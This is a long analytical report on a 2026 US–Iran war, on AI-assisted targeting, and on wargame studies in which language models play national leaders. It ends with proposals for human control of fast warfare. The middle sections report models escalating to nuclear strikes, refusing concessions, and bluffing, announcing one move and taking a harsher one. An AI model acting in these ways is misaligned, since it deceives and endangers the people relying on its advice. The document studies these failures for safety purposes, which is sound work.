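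### How many strikes fit into an exchange of proposals

On 25 March Pakistani officials gave Iran a 15-point American proposal. Under it, Iran would end its nuclear programme, limit its missiles, reopen Hormuz and restrict its support for armed groups, and the United States would ease sanctions. Iran refused and sent back five points, including reparations and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait. Pakistan and China produced their own plan on 31 March. Another Pakistani draft followed on 5 April, and Iran answered with ten points. On 7 April, Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight", then accepted a two-week ceasefire that began on 8 April in Iran.

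The exchange of proposals took two weeks, which is quick for diplomacy. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much bombing such an exchange can contain. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, after 38 days, so

13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 340 a day, and 340 × 14 ≈ 4,800 in two weeks.

A common calculation divides the total of 13,000 by 30 days instead of 38, following accounts such as O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), which put that total at the one-month mark. The result, about 430 a day and 6,000 in two weeks, is too high, since the official total was still 12,300 on 1 April, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026).

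An average also hides changes from week to week. Rudaw reported that CENTCOM had announced a total of 9,000 targets on 24 March, the day before the American proposal reached Iran. The table lists the announced totals, which are all rounded down, so the daily rates are rough.

| Date | Targets struck since 28 February | Average per day since the previous total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | 1,000+ | – |
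| 11 March | 5,500+ | 450 |
| 24 March | 9,000+ | 270 |
| 1 April | 12,300+ | 410 |
| 6 April | 13,000+ | 140 |

American forces therefore struck roughly 4,000 targets while the two governments exchanged proposals, and there is no sign that they slowed the attacks in the first week to let Iran consider the offer. A government may reasonably keep up the pressure while it negotiates. In Slantchev's model of wartime bargaining, heavy losses make the weaker side lower its demands, but in April Iran still wanted reparations, an end to sanctions and a say over the strait. The United States had moved further, since Trump called Iran's ten points a workable basis for negotiation a month after demanding unconditional surrender. Outsiders can't tell how much the bombing, or the threat to Iran's power plants, influenced its leaders' decision to accept a ceasefire.

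### A memorandum and its collapse

Vice President JD Vance met Araghchi and the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, in Islamabad on 11 April and left the next day without an agreement. The United States then blockaded Iran's ports. On 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely.

On 17 June the two governments signed a one-page, 14-point memorandum. Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026) summarises its terms as an immediate end to the fighting, a reopened strait and 60 days of talks on a final nuclear deal. The memorandum put off the nuclear question, the one aim Trump had never dropped, though he said it achieved everything he had set out to do and more.

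The memorandum also did not settle who would control the strait. Within a week Ghalibaf said that Iran would administer it, according to CNA's *Iran chief negotiator says Hormuz will be administered by Tehran* (2026). Iran apparently took "reopening" Hormuz to mean running it, while the United States wanted free passage. On 8 July, after attacks on commercial ships and strikes by both sides, Trump declared the ceasefire over, according to Irvine and Datoc's *Trump says Iran ceasefire is 'over'* (2026). Talks about the strait continued. Four days later, The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) described American demands for a public promise not to attack ships and for passage without tolls.

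American aircraft then bombed targets around the strait for two weeks. In late July Cooper advised stopping, saying that the designated targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). He was talking about the strikes near Hormuz, though later accounts, including O'Connor's, applied the phrase to Iran as a whole. About 20% of the original campaign's objectives remained, according to Aaj News' *CENTCOM chief urged Trump to halt Hormuz bombing campaign*, and Cooper said that going after them would mean a broader offensive. The Washington Examiner's *Trump hits pause on Iran war, amid reports of depleted US munitions* noted that Caine was also worried about low stocks of the missiles that defend American forces and their allies.

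Trump paused the strikes on 24 July, partly on Cooper's advice. The command that had gained most from faster targeting could therefore also recognise when more of it would achieve little. On 19 August, two days after the deadline for a final deal, Trump announced a campaign of "Economic Warfare" instead.

### The position in December

Indirect talks resumed in September. Iran offered to reopen Hormuz and restart nuclear negotiations within seven days if the United States lifted its blockade, waived sanctions on Iranian oil and observed a ceasefire that included Lebanon, according to PBS News' *Iran has suggested a deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). AFP's *Iran says in 'intensive' negotiations with US to avert war* (2026) reported that Iran called the talks "intensive" on 2 November. The next day Trump's party lost control of Congress, partly because of the war and the rise in fuel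 prices.

That month Qatar gave both sides a draft interim deal. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) outlines its terms. The United States would end the blockade and release some frozen Iranian money, and Iran would admit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement it had made with Oman, and nuclear talks would follow. Washington objected to the arrangement with Oman.

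Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials on 3 December to make sure they gave Tehran the same message. The two countries had been talking to different people. Qatar usually deals with Ghalibaf, Araghchi and the head of Iran's national security council, while the United Arab Emirates has a channel to the commander of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that does most of the fighting around Hormuz. With so many people involved, even a generous offer takes time to pass along.

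On 5 December Araghchi said the June memorandum could still be a basis for negotiation, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Two days later ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the talks were stalled, the blockade was in force, and both sides were still exchanging strikes, though at a lower level than in March.

### Did leaders mistake speed for success?

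Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, targeting systems produce as many potential targets as possible, and nobody uses them to assess whether more strikes will win the war. Trump's remarks in March fit this criticism well. He cited the damage and the timetable as signs that the war was nearly over, though he had not yet offered Iran any terms.

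Those remarks are weak evidence of what Trump privately believed, since a president has every reason to talk up a victory. American commanders in Vietnam made a similar mistake without AI when they treated counts of enemy dead as a measure of success. Faster software gives leaders a bigger number to announce each day, but they still decide whether to judge success by it.

Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames the US Air Force's obsession with tempo. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each one got just under three minutes of thought. He divides the length of a day by the number of targets, which would be right if one person had handled them all in turn. But many teams worked at once, and they had studied some of the targets for months. His figure shows how quickly targets were being processed overall, but it doesn't measure how long anyone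 spent on a strike.

His main example is the bombing of a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day. By O'Connor's count, it killed 156 people, 120 of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard site, and the targeting data apparently dated from before the school opened about ten years earlier. American officials have told reporters that the United States was involved, but the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Arquilla says that people approved the strike without checking recent satellite images.

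Haste on the day does not seem to fully explain Minab. A fixed military site was probably on the list that American planners had spent months preparing, so they would have had plenty of time to notice a school. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such errors often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up that kind of error. Planners may therefore have missed the old data during the months of preparation, before it was used in the faster stage of targeting.

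The strike also did political damage. At the UN Security Council, Iran's ambassador has cited the use of AI in the war to portray the American and Israeli attacks as unlawful. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains how British targeting teams try to foresee such harm. A legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser asks whether the team should carry it out, since even a lawful strike might anger a country whose help a settlement will require. The policy adviser's judgement follows no fixed rule, so it is hard to automate and easy to skip when the queue of targets grows.

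### Other reasons the war did not end

The dates are the main evidence against any claim that speed prevented a settlement. The heavy bombing lasted less than six weeks. It was followed by three months of uneasy ceasefire, including part of the period set aside for a final deal, and then five months of much lighter fighting. The governments had plenty of time to negotiate but did not agree. A slower air campaign in March would not have changed the questions that divided them in November.

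The war's unclear aims explain more. An air force can sink a navy without the enemy's consent, but a lasting end to Iran's nuclear programme requires its government to admit inspectors and keep its word for years. In the war's first week, Trump was calling for that government's overthrow. Iranian leaders who believed him had little reason to think that concessions would save them. When he later wanted a deal, he had to convince them that he no longer sought the overthrow he had called for in March.

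But clearer aims would not necessarily have been achievable. Air power can destroy factories and launchers, but it cannot search a tunnel for uranium or guard it. In May Cooper told the Senate that the campaign had reduced the Iranian threat without removing it. "It's a very large country," he said, according to Air Force Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (2026). Arquilla himself describes the war as another failure of strategic bombing, this time with help from AI. His argument is about what bombing can achieve, and it would also apply to a slower campaign.

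Iran's hold on Hormuz is probably the most important reason. Iran could not stop American aircraft, but it could make the war expensive for everyone who buys oil just by frightening shipowners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran can attack ten ships a day and American strikes destroy 90% of its means of doing so. Iran could still attack one ship a day, and most owners would keep their tankers away. British maritime authorities recorded six incidents involving tankers in the region between 4 and 6 December and classed five as attacks. An Iranian naval commander says that traffic through the strait has fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day. He has reason to exaggerate, but nobody disputes that the fall is very large.

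The closed strait and the blockade made the war more damaging to both sides, which in Fearon's model should have widened the range of settlements that both would prefer to fighting. The two governments have not reached a deal, perhaps because each expects the other to give way first. How quickly a staff can process targets makes little difference in a contest of endurance.

The two sides also face a commitment problem. Araghchi complained on 6 December that whenever Iran negotiates, the Americans start a war or break an agreement. Washington has seen Iran sign a memorandum to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and then claim the right to run it. Neither wants to go first, because Iran would lose its best leverage by reopening the strait and the United States would lose its own by lifting the blockade.

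Speed did more to shape how the war began. The prospect of beating Iran's forces in about a month made it easier to start a war without deciding what agreement Iran's government would have to sign, much as confidence in a small, fast force had in 2003. That prospect also made Hormuz look like a problem that a quick victory would solve. On 10 March, Caine gave keeping ships moving through the strait as one reason for sinking Iran's navy. By 21 March, Cooper could report that the navy was no longer sailing, but the strait was still closed.

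| War | Battlefield decision | War aims settled | Settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran, 2026 | None that ended the war; Trump declared all military objectives met on 7 April 2026 | Never fully; denying Iran a nuclear weapon was constant from 28 February, while the demand for unconditional surrender gave way to a proposed deal by 25 March | None by 7 December 2026; the ceasefire of 8 April and the memorandum of 17 June collapsed on 8 July |

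## Simulated crises: what happens when machines act or advise faster than leaders can respond

In the war against Iran, software proposed targets and people approved them. No war has yet had machines choosing the moves on both sides, so the evidence about what would happen comes from games. People who worry about such a war often combine two claims. The first is that machines escalate where people would hold back. The second is that machines, whatever they choose, act too fast for anyone to stop them, resulting in one of the "flash wars" that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists among the feared effects of military AI.

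Either claim can be true without the other. Even a cautious machine can start a war if it misreads a radar track and nobody can recall it, and an aggressive one is much less dangerous if a minister has a day to overrule it.

### RAND's game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons, and the players could decide how much freedom to give their machines. Yuna Wong, the report's first author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question behind the game was whether a crisis can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at that speed.

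The game's designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Wong says the game changed once the fighting killed people. The machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage".

The players also changed how much freedom their systems had to signal resolve. A government that has handed control to machines cannot easily back down, which makes its threat more believable but also takes away its means of stopping. RAND concluded that crewed ships and aircraft may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attacker expects a government to react more strongly to the death of a crew than to the loss of a drone.

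Calming a crisis looked even harder. A commander trying to do so may hold fire after a loss or pull ships back, hoping the other side notices. RAND judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. Leaders could therefore choose restraint in time and still fail to calm the crisis if the opposing machines treated a withdrawal as just another ship movement.

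RAND's game is directly relevant to the claim that machines can act faster than leaders can respond, because it put people and fast machines in the same crisis. But it was a single exploratory game, and the machines did not exist, so people had to imagine how they would behave. The game identified a plausible way for speed to lead to unwanted escalation, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

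### Language models as players

Large language models can read an account of a crisis and write an order in reply, so researchers can use them to play national leaders in simulations. Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. In each run, copies of one model controlled all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons.

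Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The answers overlapped considerably, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed. Both studies examined judgement and gave no one a chance to interrupt a machine. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

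### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave newer models much longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads and the other a far larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

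In each turn, a model assessed the situation, then forecast what its opponent would do, and then chose both a *signal* (what it announced) and an *action* (what it did). The two did not have to match, and Payne separated them so that he could see when a model bluffed. Both sides chose at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over.

The models picked from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender through protests and conventional attacks to nuclear war against cities. They saw a description of each option but not its score. The side with the higher score took territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level option, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that this was a mistake.

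In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations. Payne reports that someone used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and aimed at military targets, in 95% of games. He counts any game in which either side reached the option for a limited nuclear strike or anything scored higher. Two of the higher options are threats against cities, so the share of games in which someone fired a nuclear weapon may be somewhat lower.

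All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Claude threatened cities in 64% of its games but never attacked them.

Nuclear threats rarely made the opponent back down. After a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, perhaps partly because announcements were a poor guide to what a model would do next. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in the middle of the range, where nuclear options begin, Claude went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Slantchev's bargainers learn from each other's offers, but in these simulations a side that trusted what it had learned early in the game could end up worse off later.

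Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models chose none of them in about 650 decisions. The mildest option they chose was a return to the starting line, which they selected 45 times.

Payne finds this alarming, and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to concede. A simpler explanation could be the rules of his game. A model that stopped fighting and proposed a ceasefire while its opponent attacked lost territory and got nothing in return. A game could end by knockout, surrender, mutual destruction or running out of turns, but not by a treaty, so it left out Fearon's bargaining range. The models may well be bad at making peace, but they had little opportunity in this game to show otherwise.

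### What a deadline did

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table leaves out the games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in deadline games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
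| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed its behavior most when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it was restrained, its opponents learned that they could pressure it, and it lost. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of open-ended games and in every deadline game. In one twelve-turn crisis, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

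In another game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, and its written reasoning included the line "there is no future turn to recover". An example with invented numbers shows why the last turn is different. Suppose a nuclear strike gains 3 points of territory and the enemy's reprisals take back 1 point on every later turn. With five turns still to follow, the strike loses 2 points overall. On the last turn it gains all 3, because the game ends before the enemy can respond.

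Real wars have no final turn of this kind, since a country that has just suffered a nuclear strike will not stop fighting when a deadline passes, like the expiry of a mining permit. But governments do face deadlines that change what they want to do, such as the ceasefire that Israel's ministers expected in June 1967.

Another weakness of the comparison, which Payne acknowledges in a footnote, is that he did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline, so the deadline games also had different stories. In one, the models read that the side striking first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that defeat meant the end of the regime and that they had to consider all options. Payne answers that each model behaved in a recognisable way across different stories, which suggests that the deadline explains the change in behaviour.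 That is reasonable evidence for some effect, but it can't separate the effect of running out of time from the effect of facing annihilation.

An earlier experiment, *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), found that time pressure mattered much less. Chupilkin asked a small OpenAI model 64,000 times whether it would order a military intervention, on a scale from 0 to 100, while varying seven facts about the situation. A closing window of opportunity made no clear difference in most scenarios, though it had more effect on two more advanced models. Strong support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high probability of quick victory raised it by about 23. The second result is uncomfortable because governments have often overestimated their chances of quick victory.

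The two results are compatible because waiting in Chupilkin's scenarios risked only missing a chance, whereas a losing model in Payne's deadline games faced certain defeat. Neither provides much evidence about machine speed, because a deadline of 12 turns limits the number of moves, not the time a player has to think about each one.

### Newer models, and many more answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they described the danger. They gave each version to every model five times, which produced 380,560 answers.

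In crisis scenarios, all eight models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

This looks like a flat contradiction of Payne, but part of the gap comes from counting answers instead of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, which means about 31 separate decisions by the two sides. If each decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a game would be

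1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47.

A choice that looks very rare in a questionnaire would therefore occur in nearly half of all games. Reaching Payne's 95% would take a rate of about 9% per decision. Something about his games evidently made nuclear use more likely. The obvious candidates are an opponent who retaliates, rules that reward the higher bid, and stories that warn against weakness. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with no opponent, so their study is not a replication of his.

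Their other main finding, that the models often gave inconsistent answers, matters more for machines that advise. All five runs of the same crisis question produced the same answer only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but a leader who asks once in an emergency can't tell whether the advice reflects the situation or chance.

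### Is the escalation in the machine or in the game?

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected to see the escalation that Rivera and Payne had reported, but did not see it at first. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed neighbours with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They held nuclear demonstrations but found ways out of the crisis. League and Dawson then gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third version, they told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

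League and Dawson suggest that a game's objective contributes more to escalation than the model's character does. They ran each version only a few times and admit they can't separate the effect of having no set goal from the effect of free-form moves. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to test the two effects separately.

If they are right, the result is only partly reassuring. A government that used such a system in a war would certainly give it an objective, and governments like objectives such as "on our terms." Clausewitz expected the political aim to determine how much effort to put into a war. A machine with an unlimited aim and no instruction about what to give up for peace would lack that measure, so someone would have to supply it in advance.

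Limiting models to a fixed list of actions also distorts the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with the added option "None of the above". Models chose it in 19% of the crisis answers and in 14 of the 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperation with conditions attached. Most wars end through offers such as "we will stop if you withdraw", which a list of single actions leaves out.

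Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, trace the escalation to the text the models were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it. Their private doubts mostly go unpublished. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. The models may have learned from this writing the same neglect of how wars end that Iklé complained about.

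Panda and Reddie also think it is a mistake to treat games between models as evidence of how people would fight. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement, and a game without people can only show how the software behaves. Payne agrees with much of this. He says that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that he wants to learn where their reasoning resembles human reasoning and where it differs.

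All three models received the same briefings but behaved very differently. He fairly cites this in answer to the charge that his Cold War setting determined their behavior. The differences show that the models have dispositions of their own, but they can't show how much all three would have escalated under different rules.

The absence of real stakes is harder to assess. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat the exercise as fiction. League and Dawson point out that human players have a similar problem, because wargames encourage them to act more than they would in real life. Payne adds that the taboo against nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, which models do not feel. If so, their calm discussion of nuclear strikes would carry over at least partly to real use. But nobody has data on how people or models behave in a nuclear war, so researchers cannot compare simulated behavior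 with real behavior.

### The case that machines could restrain leaders

People can be less cautious than machines. George Mason University compared a human US National Security Council with an AI one in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that the people repeatedly escalated and showed that they were willing to confront China directly, while the AI council played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The AI council's priorities also changed little, whereas the people turned from immediate provocations to larger strategic concerns. That shift could reflect good judgement or a loss of focus, depending on what China was doing. Lamparth's comparison with experts suggested that machines were less cautious than people, so which is more cautious seems to depend on the model and the scenario.

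Some of Chupilkin's results favour machine advice. The model gave more weight to deaths and economic damage when a war was popular and looked winnable. Chupilkin contrasts this with the common view that leaders care less about such harm when the public supports them. An adviser who raised the likely harm of a popular war would have been useful in Washington in early 2003, before the invasion of Iraq.

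A model can also decline to act on a rushed briefing. In one crisis, Payne told the players that the enemy was about to launch. Claude opened by returning its forces to the starting line, because its intelligence had significant gaps and acting on it could cause the war it was trying to avoid. One would want this caution from an adviser in a crisis, but Claude later escalated step by step and won the game.

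Better information didn't always improve the decision. Shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it in one game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's repeated false alarms "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but it still forecast only a threat. When GPT-5.2 played itself, both sides were cautious and avoided nuclear war, but they didn't settle the dispute. Over 40 turns, neither went beyond stating that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and one side slowly lost territory.

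Speed could help leaders deal with the unstable advice that Jensen and colleagues found. A staff can ask a model the same question fifty times in minutes and compare the answers, which a cabinet can't do with its foreign minister. If the answers disagree, the leader learns that the case is uncertain. This only works if the government is willing to use the time it has saved to check the advice.

### What nobody has measured

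Nearly all these experiments test judgement rather than speed. Payne's game waited for both players before each turn, and a turn could have represented a minute or a week. Jensen and Chupilkin put questions to models without an opponent or a time limit. In League and Dawson's crises, no human leader was trying to catch up with the machines. RAND's one game in 2020, which used imaginary machines, remains the most direct test of whether people can regain control of a crisis that fast machines have started.

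Researchers could better test the effect of speed by running the same crisis many times with a person who is allowed to stop it, varying only how many moves the machines make before that person sees what has happened. If escalation is as common when the person checks after every move as when they check after every hundred, speed is not the main problem.

Until someone does this, the best argument about speed comes from the arithmetic of repeated choices. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous move in one of every fifty decisions, on average, and its decisions are independent. If a person reviews its conduct after every ten decisions, the chance that it has already made a dangerous move by the time of a review is about 18%. If the review comes after every hundred, the chance is about 87%, even though the risk in each decision is the same. Similarly, a faster telegraph office in July 1914 would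 have made the tsar's first order irrevocable without making him more warlike.

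## Proposals for keeping leaders in control: pauses, limits, hotlines and faster decision-making

Most proposals for keeping governments in charge of a fast war would slow or limit the fighting. For example, reviewing a machine's conduct after every ten decisions instead of every hundred catches more dangerous moves in time, but the machine has to wait for the review. A few proposals would instead help governments decide faster. Nearly all the proposals have precedents, and the best-known one for an automatic pause comes from a stock market.

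### Five seconds in Chicago

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 600 points in five minutes, then regained most of the loss within another twenty. A fund manager had been using a program to sell futures, contracts whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, at first bought these contracts, but then began to sell too and ended up trading them back and forth among themselves.

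This created a loop. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If the traders' software passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 50,000, the program would sell 4,500, although no new buyer had appeared. Each program was following its instructions, but nobody had designed the seller's program to account for how its own sales affected the market.

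At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and prices began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline supports its account.

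The pause covered only the futures. At about the same time, buyers were disappearing from the market for individual shares, some of which sold for a penny. Regulators later approved a wider rule that requires every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

An exchange can impose a halt because every trade goes through its computers. The halt binds all traders at once, so nobody gains by ignoring it, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades afterwards, as they did that evening. Governments cannot undo a missile strike, and two armies have no intermediary that can halt them both, so each government can pause only its own machines and hope that the other does the same.

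A little algebra shows when that hope is good enough. Suppose a pause by both sides would remove a danger of runaway escalation that costs each of them *L*. Suppose also that a side that fights on while the other pauses gains ground worth *g* at the other's expense. If a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its opponent will pause, pausing is the better choice when

*qL* > *g*, or *q* > *g*/*L*.

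If *L* is 10 and *g* is 2, a government needs to be only a little over 20% sure that the other side will pause too. If *g* is 9, it needs to be more than 90% sure. A mutual pause is therefore easiest to arrange when a few minutes' advantage matters little, such as when two fleets' drones are shadowing each other and nobody has fired. It is hardest to arrange in the middle of an offensive, although leaders may want a pause most then.

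The calculation also assumes that governments know how bad runaway escalation would be, which they did not in July 1914. A pause is also hard to verify, because an enemy that has stopped firing may only be reloading. And an enemy that learns what triggers the pause might stage an incident to trigger it just before attacking.

A government can still make its own side pause before a few especially consequential acts, such as crossing a border. Kaiser Wilhelm personally ordered such a pause when he stopped the division that was about to enter Luxembourg. A pause would not stop the enemy's machines, but it would prevent a government's own software from starting something its leaders had not chosen.

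### Limits on time, area and targets

The Pentagon already requires some limits on weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Testing must give enough confidence that such a weapon will finish its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". For example, a drone sent to hunt radar sets in one valley for an hour would have to stop or get further input from an operator when the hour ended.

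This rule is well designed for a fast war because the weapon stops by default, even if the enemy is jamming the radio and headquarters can't get a message through. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original policy in 2012, notes that it limited only the weapon's operating time and that the 2023 revision added a limit on area. The revision also softened the standard of proof, from having to "ensure" that weapons behave this way to having to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

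Limits on targets are harder to write. Under the directive, an operator who uses a semi-autonomous weapon must select either a single target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which a brigade sends a drone swarm after a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original group.

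The directive's limits also apply at the tactical level, to each engagement separately. A thousand engagements could each stay within their limits on time and area and still add up to a war that no minister had chosen. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or software that isn't part of a weapon system, which seems to exclude most of what Maven did in the war against Iran. Certain autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review in cases of "urgent military need", when haste is most likely to cause mistakes.

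President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also calls for the government to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but doesn't set a priority between these goals when they conflict. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy.

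A draft defence bill in Congress would go further, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would require ways for people to intervene in or stop an autonomous system's actions, and records of how the system selected its targets. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check these systems.

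The House committee's version would address the gap around targeting software. It would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. These changes would bring the limits closer to the operational level, where a campaign can go beyond its purpose.

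Meanwhile the Pentagon is building an organisation to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new headquarters should start working by October 2027. Pete Hegseth named the project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows beat a larger French army, though Vincent points out that France won the war.

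A clear limit holds only if the people who can change it choose not to. In September 1950 Washington told General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces in Korea, to keep non-Korean troops away from the Chinese border. A month later, with the enemy retreating quickly, he lifted the restriction himself and told his superiors that military necessity required it. Chinese troops had already entered Korea, so his order did not bring China into the war, but it left his forces badly exposed to them. Programmers can make a limit in software harder to cross than the one MacArthur was given, but they can't settle who has the authority to change it during a successful advance.

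### Direct lines between capitals and armies

A direct line lets enemies explain themselves quickly, without either side having to trust the other's software. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Moscow and Washington took many hours to send, translate and deliver. The two governments installed a direct teleprinter link the next year. They first used it during the war of June 1967, when Kosygin sent Johnson a warning over Syria.

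India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, have had a telephone line between their directors general of military operations since the 1970s. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, though the two countries dispute how many, and over the next three days both sides used drones and missiles against each other. By the morning of 10 May they were attacking each other's air bases.

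The line existed throughout the fighting but did not stop it at the start. India's director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards that he had tried to explain the first strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, and that Pakistan had replied that a severe response was inevitable. At 3.35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, the Pakistani director, Major General Kashif Abdullah, telephoned him, and they agreed to stop all firing from 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the directors spoke again on 12 May and the ceasefire held.

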